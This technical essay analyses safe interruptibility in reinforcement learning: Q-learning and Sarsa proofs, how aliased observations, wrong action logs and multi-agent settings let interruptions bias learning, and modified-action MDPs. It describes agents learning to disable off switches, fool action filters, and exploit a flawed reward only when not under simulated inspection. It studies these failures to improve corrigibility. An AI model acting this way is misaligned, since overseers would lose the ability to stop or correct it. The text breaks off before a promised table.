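# Safe Interruptibility When an Agent's Perception Is Unreliable

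## What safe interruptibility guarantees, and what it assumes about perception

A learning agent is safely interruptible if people can stop it or take over its controls as often as they need to while it learns, and it does not learn to avoid these interventions or bring them about. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau, who worked at Google DeepMind, and Armstrong defined this property mathematically and proved that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, has it. Newspapers misleadingly called the result Google's "big red button". As El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues remarked in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), anyone can install an off switch, and the hard part is to train an agent that does not learn to keep people away from it.

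The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with which Stuart Armstrong was affiliated, placed the work within the study of corrigibility. A corrigible agent helps its makers correct, improve or replace it instead of resisting them. Interruptibility is one part of this: indifference to people overriding the agent's actions, as opposed to changing its goals. Policy documents use the word more broadly. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), interruptibility means that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. This requirement applies to a whole deployment, including the people who run it, whereas Orseau and Armstrong's property concerns only how repeated interruptions affect the agent's learning.

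The proofs of safe interruptibility assume that the agent knows exactly what situation it is in, but a car that perceives the road through cameras and a radio link does not have that certainty. In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) objected that earlier work on safe interruptibility assumed both perfect perception and an operator who can interrupt the agent in any state. Understanding how much the guarantees depend on these assumptions requires the definitions and at least an outline of the proofs.

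### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through rewards. At each time step, the agent is in some state, which is everything about its situation that matters to the task. It picks an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, which may involve chance. The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process (MDP), assumes the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

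A reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its size, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.5, an endless run of rewards of 1 is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. The agent's task is to find the policy with the largest expected discounted total.

Most of the theory of interruptions relies on Q-values. Q(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. If the agent had the Q-values of the best policy, it could simply pick the action with the highest Q-value in each state, called the greedy action. Instead, it starts with guesses and corrects them after every step. It has to explore because it never corrects its guess for an action it never tries. The simplest method, ε-greedy exploration, picks a random action with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise, and shrinks ε towards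 zero as learning goes on.

Suppose the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′. Q-learning then corrects its estimate like this:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the maximum runs over all the actions a′ open to the agent in s′. Sarsa, the other algorithm that matters here, has almost the same update:

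Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, so Sarsa estimates the return from the agent's current behaviour, including its random actions. This makes it on-policy. Q-learning estimates the return from the best behaviour, whatever the agent is doing while it learns, so textbooks class it as off-policy.

Åslund and colleagues illustrate the difference with a textbook example. An agent has to cross a grid from the south-west corner to the south-east corner, and the southern edge is a cliff. While it still explores, say with ε = 0.2, a Q-learner walks close to the edge and falls off fairly often. A Sarsa learner stays further away, because its estimates for the squares near the edge include the falls. If the cliff is replaced with a zone where people interrupt the agent, the Sarsa learner stays away from that zone too.

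In an MDP, the agent observes the state itself. Many real agents get only an observation, which is whatever their sensors report. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) gives the examples of a single video game frame and a single reading of a beam's position at a particle accelerator, both of which leave out information the agent needs. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, models this by adding a set of possible observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. An agent in a POMDP can act on its latest observation alone, which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats as the naive approach, or on its whole history of observations and actions, from which it can in principle calculate how likely each state is. The exact calculation is rarely feasible, so engineers give the agent the last few observations together or train a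 recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next. These methods recover some of the missing information, but at best they approximate the direct access to the state that MDP theory assumes.

### The warehouse robot

Orseau and Armstrong introduce the problem with a robot that can either stay inside a warehouse and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. Carrying earns more because it is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, somebody has to shut it down quickly and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the walk and discounting, the expected reward per trip outside is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is less than 0.6. The robot learns from the shutdowns as if they were part of its environment, so it comes to stay indoors even though carrying matters more.

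The reward function in this story is deliberately correct. Orseau and Armstrong also assume a correct reward function, and ask only how to keep human interventions from distorting what the agent learns.

Deleting interrupted episodes from the training data can leave the agent biased. A short Alignment Forum post, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, gives a small example. Whenever the agent enters one particular state, it is interrupted and the trainers discard the whole episode. No remaining episode passes through that state, so an action that often leads there appears to lead only to its other outcomes. The agent therefore misjudges the action and ends up preferring it, which makes an interruption more likely. The bias persists even if interruptions in that state are very frequent rather than certain.

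Armstrong had earlier proposed giving the agent a reward to compensate for the loss an interruption causes. The 2016 paper instead leaves the agent's rewards and observations unchanged.

### Interruption as a temporary change of policy

During an interruption in this scheme, the agent temporarily follows a policy that its operators chose, such as stepping back from a cliff or standing still. The learning algorithm treats those actions as if the agent had chosen them itself. When the robot in the rain is shut down, shutting down counts as an action the robot took, which earns no reward, rather than as an obstacle it ran into.

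An interruption scheme has three parts. The initiation function I marks the situations in which an interruption is due. It might take the value 1 when an automatic detector places the robot on the verge of a cliff, or when a signed message arrives from a remote control, and 0 otherwise; values in between are possible. The interruption policy πᴵᴺᵀ supplies the actions while the interruption lasts. The interruption probability θ is the chance that the agent obeys. Write π for the base policy, the rule by which the agent acts when nobody intervenes. The interruptible policy then takes action a in state s with probability

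INTθ(π)(a | s) = θ·I(s)·πᴵᴺᵀ(a | s) + (1 − θ·I(s))·π(a | s)

θ is the probability that the agent switches to the interruption policy once somebody has pressed the button. Orseau and Armstrong warn against confusing it with the probability that somebody presses the button. With θ = 0, the agent follows only its base policy. With θ = 1 and I(s) = 1, it does exactly what the operators prescribed. Both θ and I are parts of the agent, not of its environment, so the agent's own equipment has to detect the press.

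Orseau and Armstrong require an agent with such a scheme to eventually act as if no interruption would ever come again. If the robot instead learned to collect as much reward as it could given the interruptions, it would stay indoors.

The exact definition compares two futures. Let the agent live through a history with interruptions, following INTθ(π). At time t, take the history so far and imagine two ways of continuing from it, both free of interruptions. In one, the agent follows the optimal policy for its environment, with value V_opt(t). In the other it follows its base policy π, with value V_base(t). The base policy is safely interruptible, in the strong sense, if for every initiation function and every interruption policy there is some sequence of probabilities θₜ, rising to 1, such that

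V_opt(t) − V_base(t) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1

and this has to hold in every environment of the class under study. There is a weak sense as well, in which only the running average of the gap has to vanish. It suits agents that never quite stop exploring and so keep having lapses. In both versions the two futures start from the same interrupted history, so an agent does not fail merely because the interruptions left it in a poor position.

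A two-state example with a discount factor of 0.5 shows that the best policy under interruptions does not meet this standard. In state s1, the agent can take action a, which earns 1 and moves it to s2, or action b, which earns 0.9 and keeps it in s1. In s2, action a earns 1, action b earns nothing, and an interruption forces the agent to take b.

Without interruptions, the agent should always take a, for a value of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Now suppose the agent obeys interruptions with probability θ = 0.5. Always choosing a earns 1 at the first step. At the second step it earns 1 only half the time, which adds 0.25 after discounting. Even if every later step earned the full 1, adding another 0.5, the total would be 1.75, and the true total is lower. An agent that stays in s1 and takes b forever is never interrupted and collects 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. The agent therefore maximises reward by avoiding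 the place where interruptions happen. The value of that policy is 0.2 below the optimum of 2 at every step, so the policy is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

In the same example, when an interruption forces a Q-learner to take b in s2, the agent receives no reward and correctly lowers its estimate for b there. Its estimate for a in s2 does not change. When the agent later takes a in s1, it updates its estimate for that action toward the reward of 1 plus half the highest Q-value in s2, which is the value of a. The update therefore uses the value of the action the agent would have chosen without interruption, however often people force b in s2. The estimates in s1 settle at 2 for a and 1.9 for b (an immediate 0.9 plus half of the optimal 2), and neither depends on θ.

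Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense if the MDP has finitely many states and actions, the agent can get from any state to any other, rewards are bounded, and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, and its base policy must become greedy in the limit.

Sarsa's update uses the action the agent actually takes next. After a in s1, that action is often the forced b, and almost always b as θ rises to 1. The discounted zero therefore lowers the estimate for a in s1 to at most 1.5, under the same generous assumptions as before, while staying in s1 is worth 1.8. Because Sarsa learns the value of the interruptible policy, including the effect of interruptions, it learns to avoid s2 and fails even the weak test.

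Safe-Sarsa fixes this with a one-line change. The agent still carries out the forced action, but for the update it draws a new a′ from its base policy. The estimate then describes what the agent would earn by following that policy, and Orseau and Armstrong prove that Safe-Sarsa has the same strong guarantee as Q-learning.

Being off-policy is not what makes an algorithm safely interruptible, although *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments by Jan Leike and colleagues, explains Q-learning's success that way. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows this using a more general model, in which the action that takes place may differ in any way from the one the policy selects. In this model, Sarsa splits into two algorithms. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the next action that takes place, while "virtual" Sarsa uses one drawn from the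 policy, much as Safe-Sarsa does. Both are usually classed as on-policy, but virtual Sarsa converges to the same answer as Q-learning and empirical Sarsa does not.

Their experiments also show a drawback of the guarantee. In one gridworld, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In another, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes most of the agent's later actions random. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Those trained with empirical Sarsa or an evolution strategy, which searches directly for policies that earn more reward, avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. An algorithm that ignores changes to the agent's actions does so whether they come from a supervisor or from damage the agent does to itself.

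In a third environment, which Langlois and Everitt designed, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in simulation and forces the agent to abort the real task if the simulated agent exploits a flaw in the reward. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both the simulation and the real task, so the supervisor kept catching it. The evolution strategy behaved well in simulation and exploited the flaw only in the real task. It earned more reward, but Langlois and Everitt still prefer the Q-learner because its failures make the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor. The guarantee therefore applies to particular learning rules, and an agent won't necessarily have it just because it is good at getting reward.

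### Why θ must stay below 1

If the agent obeyed every stop from the start, it would never try its own actions in some states. It would never update its Q-values for those actions, so the proof that Q-values converge would no longer apply. θ therefore has to start below 1. It also has to rise to 1, because an agent that ignores stops indefinitely is of little use to its operators.

Let n be the number of visits the agent has made to a state, and let c and c′ be constants between 0 and 1. Orseau and Armstrong show that it is enough to set

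ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

The worst case is a state in which somebody signals a stop on every visit. To try a particular action there, other than the greedy one and the one the operators impose, the agent must disregard the stop (probability c′/√n), explore (probability c/√n), and pick that action from the m available (probability 1/m). The probability of all three is cc′/(mn). The sum of 1/n over all n is infinite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability theory, the agent tries the action infinitely often. If θ rose faster, say as 1 − c′/n, the probability would shrink in proportion to 1/n^1.5, which has a finite sum, and the agent would try the action only finitely many times.

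With c = c′ = 1, the agent ignores one stop in ten on its hundredth visit to a state, and one in a hundred on its ten-thousandth. An alternative schedule, with ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t, depends on total time t instead of visits. It is slower still, and the agent ignores about 7 per cent of stops after a million steps. These rates are risky for a robot near a cliff. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that the schedules allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that θ could rise faster in practice. That is reasonable, but a faster schedule relies on a guess about how often people will interrupt, and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

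One of Orseau and Armstrong's results does not rely on states. It concerns an idealised agent, which no computer could run, that learns from its entire history of observations in any deterministic environment that a program could simulate. The agent goes through a fixed list of candidate models of the world and acts on the first one that its history has not contradicted, with occasional bursts of random exploration. With θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), it is safely interruptible in the weak sense. An agent like this can cope with sensors that show only part of the world, because it uses its whole history. But random sensor noise could make it permanently reject the correct model, because it rejects a model at the first contradiction.

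### Dynamic safe interruptibility

The definition so far depends on an optimal policy towards which the agent converges. Where several agents learn side by side there may be no such policy, and El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore put forward a definition that looks at single learning steps. It works for a lone agent too. An agent has dynamic safe interruptibility if, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, two conditions hold:

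1. There is a sequence θₜ rising to 1 under which the agent still visits every state, and tries every action in it, infinitely often.
2. Given the agent's current Q-values, its state and its action, the probabilities of its next Q-values do not depend on θ.

In symbols, the second condition is

P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

Q-learning satisfies this condition because, once the state and action are fixed, the reward and next state come from the environment, and θ affects neither. Ordinary Sarsa violates it because its update uses a next action drawn from a policy that depends on θ. El Mhamdi and colleagues call an update rule "neutral" when neither the rule nor the experiences it uses depend on θ in this way. They prove that a single agent with a neutral rule and a suitable exploration schedule meets both conditions.

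This definition requires less of the agent than Orseau and Armstrong's, and it does not mention optimal behaviour. Interruptions may still push the agent into some states more than others, so that it updates some estimates more often. If learning could settle on more than one outcome, this may affect which one it reaches. But the definition clearly shows why perception matters, because its second condition holds the state fixed, and an agent can only do that for states it can tell apart.

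### What the proofs take for granted

These results rely on five assumptions. The papers state some of them explicitly, while others are implicit in how they set up the model.

1. The agent observes the state. El Mhamdi and colleagues say outright that the agent knows it with certainty, and Orseau and Armstrong, when they turn to MDPs, simply rename the observation a state. The assumption fails if the sensors report something other than the true state, or if two states that call for different actions produce the same reading.
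2. The learner records the action that the machine carried out. This fails if, after an interruption, the record holds the action the agent had selected instead of the one its operators imposed.
3. The learner reads the reward correctly. This fails if the number that reaches the learning algorithm differs from the one the designers' reward function assigns to what really happened.
4. The agent recognises the stop signal. This fails if the agent misses a real signal, or reacts to one that nobody sent.
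5. Operators can interrupt the agent wherever that matters. This fails if there is a dangerous state in which their signal cannot take effect.

The whole argument for Q-learning depends on the assumption that the recorded action is the one carried out, which gets little attention. In the two-state example, the forced b in s2 did no harm because the algorithm attributed the zero reward to b. If the software instead logs the agent's own choice, a, while the motors carry out b, the zero is attributed to a. The estimate for a in s2 then falls with every interruption, and the lower value propagates back to s1 exactly as it did for Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt observe that designers could do this on purpose in the whisky environment: if the learner sees only the action before the modification, the modification becomes part of the environment and Q-learning takes it into account. That is useful in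 the whisky environment, but with an off switch the same logging choice is enough to bring back the original problem.

Orseau and Armstrong define the reward as a function of the observation, so a false observation can produce a false reward. A simulation can avoid this by computing the reward from the simulator's true state, an option that a robot learning in the field does not have. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) uses this method while training a simulated drone on deliberately degraded traffic data, so that bad sensing does not change what the drone is learning to do.

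Missed stop signals and limits on the operator's reach need not break the theorem about learning, because both definitions hold for every initiation function, including one that misses half the signals or is zero at the cliff edge. If the theorem holds, an agent that overlooks a stop will not have learned to resist being stopped, but it will still have failed to stop. Failures of observation, of the action record and of the reward are more serious because they corrupt the experience from which the agent learns.

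The effect of corrupted perception also depends on when it happens. If it happens during learning, wrong readings distort the Q-values, and the agent may finish training with a bias for or against interruptions that better sensors alone will not remove. If it happens after learning, the Q-values are right but the agent looks up the wrong ones. A warehouse robot that has learned everything correctly but mistakes the wet yard for the dry hall will do in the yard what is best in the hall. Åslund and colleagues mainly study corruption after learning, with observations that are correct up to some moment and wrong in at least one state from then on. Both problems can affect an agent that never stops learning, the kind Orseau and Armstrong care most about, because once its sensors fail it both acts on wrong readings and learns from them.

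It also matters whether the agent can tell that something is wrong. In Conrad and colleagues' simulation, the positions of other aircraft arrive at intervals and sometimes drop out, but each comes with its age, so the policy can learn to trust an old position less. Memory helps with these gaps, but interruptions can disrupt it. While a pilot or a collision-avoidance system has the controls, the recurrent network keeps taking in observations from manoeuvres it did not choose, and the drone collides more often after it regains control. The best of the three redesigned networks that Conrad and colleagues tested cut those collisions by 74 per cent compared with a standard recurrent policy. Neither definition of safe interruptibility covers this problem, because both concern what an agent learns from interruptions, not how it behaves in the minutes after one.

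An agent can do much less about corruption it does not know of. When a false reading looks like any other, the agent has no cue to slow down or fall back on memory, and if its model of its own sensors is wrong, careful reasoning from that model may only make it more confident in a wrong estimate of its state. Åslund and colleagues therefore leave such reasoning out of their analysis and assume the worst case, in which the agent cannot trust its estimate of where it is.

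## How ambiguous observations let interruptions bias learning

Interruptions don't bias Q-learning because it keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state. An agent that learns from its sensors keeps one for each action under each observation instead. If several states produce the same observation, a problem called aliasing, they share a single estimate for each action. That estimate settles at an average weighted by how often the agent is in each state. Interruptions change these weights by changing where the agent goes. A working camera that leaves out something relevant is enough to cause this, even without an attacker.

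### One view, two situations

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A robot delivers parcels to two doors that look identical to its camera. Somebody is waiting at door u, and nobody is at v. The robot can hold out the parcel (action a), which earns a reward of 1 at u and 0 at v, or put it in a locker (action b), which earns 0.6 at either door. The discount factor γ is 0, so only the immediate reward counts. A dispatcher sends the robot to u on 80 per cent of its trips.

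Without interruptions, the robot learns a value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 for a and 0.6 for b, so it holds out the parcel. If it could tell the doors apart, it would earn 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, but 0.8 is the most it can earn by acting on the camera view alone.

The way to u crosses a forklift lane. Suppose staff signal an interruption every time the robot reaches the lane, and the interruption policy sends it to v. The robot obeys with probability θ, so door u's share of its arrivals drops to 0.8(1 − θ). At θ = 0.5 the share is 40 per cent, the estimate for a is 0.4, and the robot uses the lockers. Its preference changes once θ passes 0.25. Since operators have to raise θ towards 1, the estimate for a approaches zero.

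If the staff then stop interrupting permanently, the robot again arrives at u on 80 per cent of its trips, but it keeps using the lockers and earns 0.6 a trip instead of 0.8. It can unlearn this, but slowly. If its estimate for a is a plain average over n trials at the 40 per cent share, it needs another n trials at the 80 per cent share before that estimate matches the one for b, and it now tries a only when it explores.

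Dynamic safe interruptibility requires that, given the agent's current estimates, its state and its action, the next estimates do not depend on θ. That is still true here for the real state, because holding out a parcel at u always earns 1. But the robot's table has no entry for u. It has an entry for the observation o that both doors produce, and

P(reward = 1 | o, a, θ) = P(u | o, θ) = 0.8(1 − θ)

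so the next estimate does depend on θ.

Besides picking the wrong action at the door, the robot can learn to stay away from the staff. Suppose it can choose between delivering parcels and another job worth 0.7 (ignoring discounting for the extra step). Without interruptions, a delivery is worth 0.8, so the robot delivers. With interruptions, a delivery looks worth only 0.6, so the robot takes the other job and never comes near the forklift lane. Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot stayed indoors for much the same reason, but this robot uses Q-learning, which they proved is immune to this bias when the agent sees the state. The bias can also go the other way. If staff sent the robot from v to u, deliveries would look better than they are, and the robot would come to prefer the job in which people interrupt it.

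### What Q-learning converges to when it cannot see the state

Researchers have studied Q-learning on ambiguous observations since the 1990s, mostly without considering interruptions. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), wrote that nearly all reinforcement learning theory covered MDPs, although many real tasks hide part of the state. They proved that Q-learning still converges if it treats the latest observation as the state, provided the agent picks actions at random, regardless of what it observes. However, *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* (2021) warns that it is not obvious what values it converges to, or whether they mean anything.

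More recent work gives the limit exactly. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, set out a result that goes back to Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning*. They write z for the "agent state", meaning whatever the agent bases its choice on: the latest observation, the last few, or the contents of a recurrent network. The agent gathers its experience by following a fixed behaviour policy μ. Let ζ(s | z) be the long-run share of the time that the true state is s when the agent state is z. Q-learning then converges to the solution of

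Q(z, a) = Σₛ ζ(s | z) · [r(s, a) + γ · E(max Q(z′, a′) | s, z, a)]

where the sum runs over the hidden states and E averages over what the agent may observe next. With γ = 0 this is the calculation for the two doors.

The shares ζ depend on the behaviour policy μ. In an MDP, Q-learning converges to the same values under any behaviour policy that keeps trying every action in every state. Sinha and Mahajan point out that when states are hidden, the limit changes with the behaviour policy. Interruptions replace the base policy π with the interruptible policy INTθ(π), which is another behaviour policy, so θ can affect the limit through ζ.

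The effect can be large even in a small problem. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, built one with six states, two actions and only two observations, each covering three states, and set γ to 0.9. They ran Q-learning on the latest observation under three behaviour policies, which differed only in how often they chose each action. The first policy chose the first action 20 per cent of the time under one observation and 80 per cent under the other, the second chose at random, and the third reversed the first policy's percentages. The learned policies scored 0.0, 1.064 and 2.633 respectively, and the last is the best score that any fixed rule from observation to action can reach. Nobody interrupted these agents, but an operator who often forces one of the actions changes the data in the same way.

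The theorem assumes that μ stays fixed, so it does not quite cover a real interruption scheme, where ε shrinks, θ rises and the agent's preferences change as it learns. Sinha and colleagues say that their proof does not extend to ε-greedy Q-learning or to Sarsa. The formula therefore gives the bias for a constant θ and a constant base policy. If the policy changes, the estimates may also feed back on themselves, because they alter where the agent goes and hence the weights behind the next estimates. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) relaxes some assumptions, proving convergence in a broad class of environments without the Markov property, as long as their long-run averages converge. Many practical algorithms smooth the policy by adding a term that rewards some randomness, but *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based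 Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) shows that the limit of such an algorithm still depends on the behaviour policy.

There is a further assumption that interruptions are particularly likely to break. The behaviour policy in the theorem depends only on what the agent can see, but a human operator may see more. Go back to the two doors, remove the forklift lane, and let the staff intervene at the doors themselves. They know which door is which, and at u they signal the robot to use the locker, perhaps because its arm might hit the person waiting. The robot now reaches u on 80 per cent of its trips whatever θ is. But it gets to try a at u only when it disregards the signal, so door u's share of the trials of a is

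0.8(1 − θ) / [0.8(1 − θ) + 0.2]

This is 67 per cent at θ = 0.5 and 29 per cent at θ = 0.9, and the robot switches to the lockers once θ passes 0.625. Statisticians would call this confounding, because the operator's choice of action carries information about a state the learner can't see. Adding the stop signal to the robot's observations does not help. The robot would learn that no signal means door v, which is correct only as long as the staff keep signalling. When they stop signalling altogether, it would treat every door as v.

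### When aliasing does no harm, and what memory can do

An average over hidden states depends on the weights only if the states differ. In *On Q-Learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes*, Majeed and Hutter (2018) make this precise with a condition they call state-uniformity, which requires histories that look the same to the agent to have the same optimal Q-values. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for Q-learning to converge, even with infinitely many hidden states. The convergence theorem above has no such condition because its target is different. With a fixed behaviour policy, Q-learning can settle on values that depend on that policy, whereas state-uniformity ensures that the optimal values are a fixed point whatever the weights.

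Q-learning therefore doesn't strictly need the Markov property. In an experiment in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), with γ = 0.9 and results averaged over 40 runs, Q-learning reached the optimal values even though the process it observed was not Markov. For interruptions, this means a camera need not distinguish two corridors if every action has the same value in both. It isn't enough for the same action to be best in both. If action a earned 1 at u and 0.7 at v, the robot would hold out the parcel at either door, but its estimate of a delivery's value would still change with θ, and that could change its choice between jobs.

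If the states do differ, the robot can try to tell them apart by remembering how it got there. Suppose it remembers whether it crossed the forklift lane. Then u and v have separate entries in its table, a is worth 1 in one and 0 in the other, and θ drops out. Sinha and Mahajan give two general conditions for a memory to be good enough, in which case they call it an information state:

1. The expected reward of each action, given the entire history, depends only on the contents of the memory.
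2. The probabilities of the next contents of the memory, given the entire history and the action, also depend only on its present contents.

If both hold, the limit no longer depends on the behaviour policy. The agent only needs a memory that older observations could not improve on, and does not have to identify the true state. The usual example is the belief state, the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far. It meets both conditions exactly, but calculating it requires a correct model of the environment and sensors, which a learning agent lacks at the start.

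With a memory that only approximately meets the conditions, the loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) · [error in predicted rewards + γ · K · error in predicted memory]

compared with the best policy that uses the whole history. Here K measures how much the learned values vary. With γ = 0.9 the factor in front is 20, so the bound promises little unless the memory is very good. Still, the bound holds for any behaviour policy the theorem covers, and so it limits how much damage an interruption pattern can do. It also suggests a practical step. Engineers can train a recurrent network to predict what comes next as well as to choose actions, which Sinha and Mahajan report made agents considerably better at the larger tasks in a set of gridworlds.

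The length of memory needed varies widely between tasks. *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021) gives an error bound for finite windows that depends on the window's length N and on how quickly new observations would correct an observer with a wrong initial belief. In its worked example, one term in the bound shrinks like 0.7ᴺ, which is below 0.03 when N is 10. By contrast, Sinha and colleagues describe a maze where the agent learns at the entrance whether to turn left or right at the far end of a corridor, and nothing in the corridor repeats the message. If the corridor is 2n cells long, a window of the last m observations and actions is enough only if m is greater than 2n.

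The forklift lane resembles this maze, and interruptions make the problem harder. Suppose the robot crosses the lane six steps before it reaches the door and remembers ten steps. If staff hold it for five steps after the crossing, it no longer remembers the crossing when it reaches the door, and u looks like v again. A memory window long enough for uninterrupted trips can therefore fail on exactly the interrupted ones. A recurrent network has no fixed cut-off, but Conrad and colleagues' drone collided more often after a pilot had taken over for a while, which suggests that interruptions can impair recurrent memory too.

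Giving an agent a clock takes fewer resources than giving it a longer memory, and Sinha and colleagues show that it can improve performance considerably. In their six-state problem, an agent that alternated between two rules could score 6.793, compared with 2.633 for one that used a single rule. But what the agent learned still depended on the behaviour policy, and it scored only 0.532 under the least suitable of the three policies they tried.

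### Other agents' interruptions as hidden state

An agent may see its surroundings perfectly and still not know what other agents are doing or whether people have just interrupted them. El Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, while Bob, in the car behind, never intervenes. Adam doesn't brake when Bob's car is very close, because he is afraid of a collision. Braking slows both cars down, and their reward depends on speed, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, despite a small penalty. When there is snow on the road and Adam needs to brake, he no longer dares to, even though his own car still obeys him completely.

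El Mhamdi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of learner. Joint-action learners observe what every agent did and keep a Q-value for each combination of actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that dynamic safe interruptibility carries over from the single-agent case to these learners. If the update rule is neutral and the agents explore enough, interruptions do not affect what an agent learns from a given state and combination of actions. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and ten agents with four actions each have over a million in every state. Independent learners keep Q-values for their own actions only and treat everyone else as part of the environment. They need far fewer Q-values, but they can't see the other agents' actions.

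A game with a single state is enough to break the guarantee for independent learners. Two agents, A and B, each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 if their choices match. People may force A to play 0 and B to play 1. Suppose B currently prefers 1. When A plays 0, it earns the reward only if B disregards its interruption, explores, and happens to pick 0, which has probability

(1 − θ) · ε/2

With ε = 0.2, this falls from 10 per cent at θ = 0 to 1 per cent at θ = 0.9. A's estimate for playing 0 therefore depends on θ, even though A uses ordinary Q-learning and knows its state and its own action perfectly. The mathematics is the same as for the two doors, with B's action replacing the hidden door.

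El Mhamdi and colleagues restore the guarantee by having all the agents discard any step in which one of them was interrupted. After each step, every agent receives a signal that tells it whether this happened, so the agents learn only from steps in which they all followed their base policies.

The agents discard data without introducing the bias that deleting interrupted episodes can cause, because they drop single steps instead of whole episodes and because an interruption in this model affects a step only through the actions. Once the state and every agent's actions are fixed, whether a step is kept does not depend on its outcome.

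This approach loses experience. If people interrupt each of ten agents independently in 10 per cent of steps, only about 35 per cent of steps (0.9¹⁰) will have no interruptions.

The proof also assumes that the signal is always right. A short calculation suggests how much depends on that. Take the matching game, let people signal B to play 1 at every step, and suppose that A's detector notices a fraction d of the interruptions that take effect and never raises a false alarm. Among the steps that A keeps, the share in which B was in fact under interruption is

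θ(1 − d) / (1 − θd)

With a detector that catches 99 per cent of interruptions, the contaminated share is 8 per cent at θ = 0.9 and about 50 per cent at θ = 0.99, and it approaches 100 per cent as θ approaches 1. The more reliably B obeys, the fewer genuine steps remain, until the missed interruptions outnumber them. These figures assume constant interruption, which is the worst case. If people signal in only one step in ten, the contaminated share stays near 0.1 per cent even at θ = 1. A good detector is therefore adequate where interruptions are rare, but it does not restore the guarantee for every possible pattern of interruptions, which the definition requires.

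False alarms matter less if they are random, since they only waste data. But a detector that infers interruptions from their effects, such as one that treats any sudden braking as a human takeover, would delete steps based on their outcomes. The agent would then underestimate how often the car in front brakes, the same bias that deleting interrupted episodes can cause.

### When the log holds the wrong action

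The action itself can also be ambiguous. Langlois and Everitt's model, mentioned earlier for its two versions of Sarsa, can describe this precisely. The model, called a modified-action MDP, adds to an ordinary MDP a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. An interruption scheme is one such function. Because P_A may depend on the whole policy and not only on what the policy would do in s, the model also covers a supervisor who inspects the agent before letting it proceed.

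In an ordinary MDP, an algorithm can search directly for the policy with the highest return, solve the equation for the optimal Q-values, or repeatedly evaluate and improve its current policy, and all three approaches lead to an optimal policy. Langlois and Everitt prove that the approaches can lead to different policies when something modifies the agent's actions. Q-learning solves the equation for the optimal Q-values, which contains the rewards, the transition probabilities and a maximum over actions, but no policy, so the modification P_A does not affect the equation. Q-learning therefore converges to the values it would have learned without modification, as long as it still tries every action in every state infinitely often. ε-greedy exploration does not ensure this, since the modification may block the actions the agent needs to try.

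An algorithm that does respond to overrides can resist them in two ways. It can steer towards states where they restrict it less, for instance by disabling an off switch, or it can shape its policy so that the override does not trigger. Langlois and Everitt cite an example of the second from 2018 work by William Saunders and colleagues, in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter on its actions. Evolution strategies can do both, while empirical Sarsa can only do the first, because it accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one. The equations for empirical Sarsa may also have no solution, in which case the convergence proof does not apply.

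In the environment with the simulated check, the agent chooses between a simulation and the real task, and the environment reverses its choice 10 per cent of the time. Doing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flawed reward earns 1 and 3 respectively. If the supervisor's check catches the agent, the agent has to abort the real task and earns −3. The table gives the behaviour that Langlois and Everitt found in all 100 training runs, with the average return that follows from these rewards.

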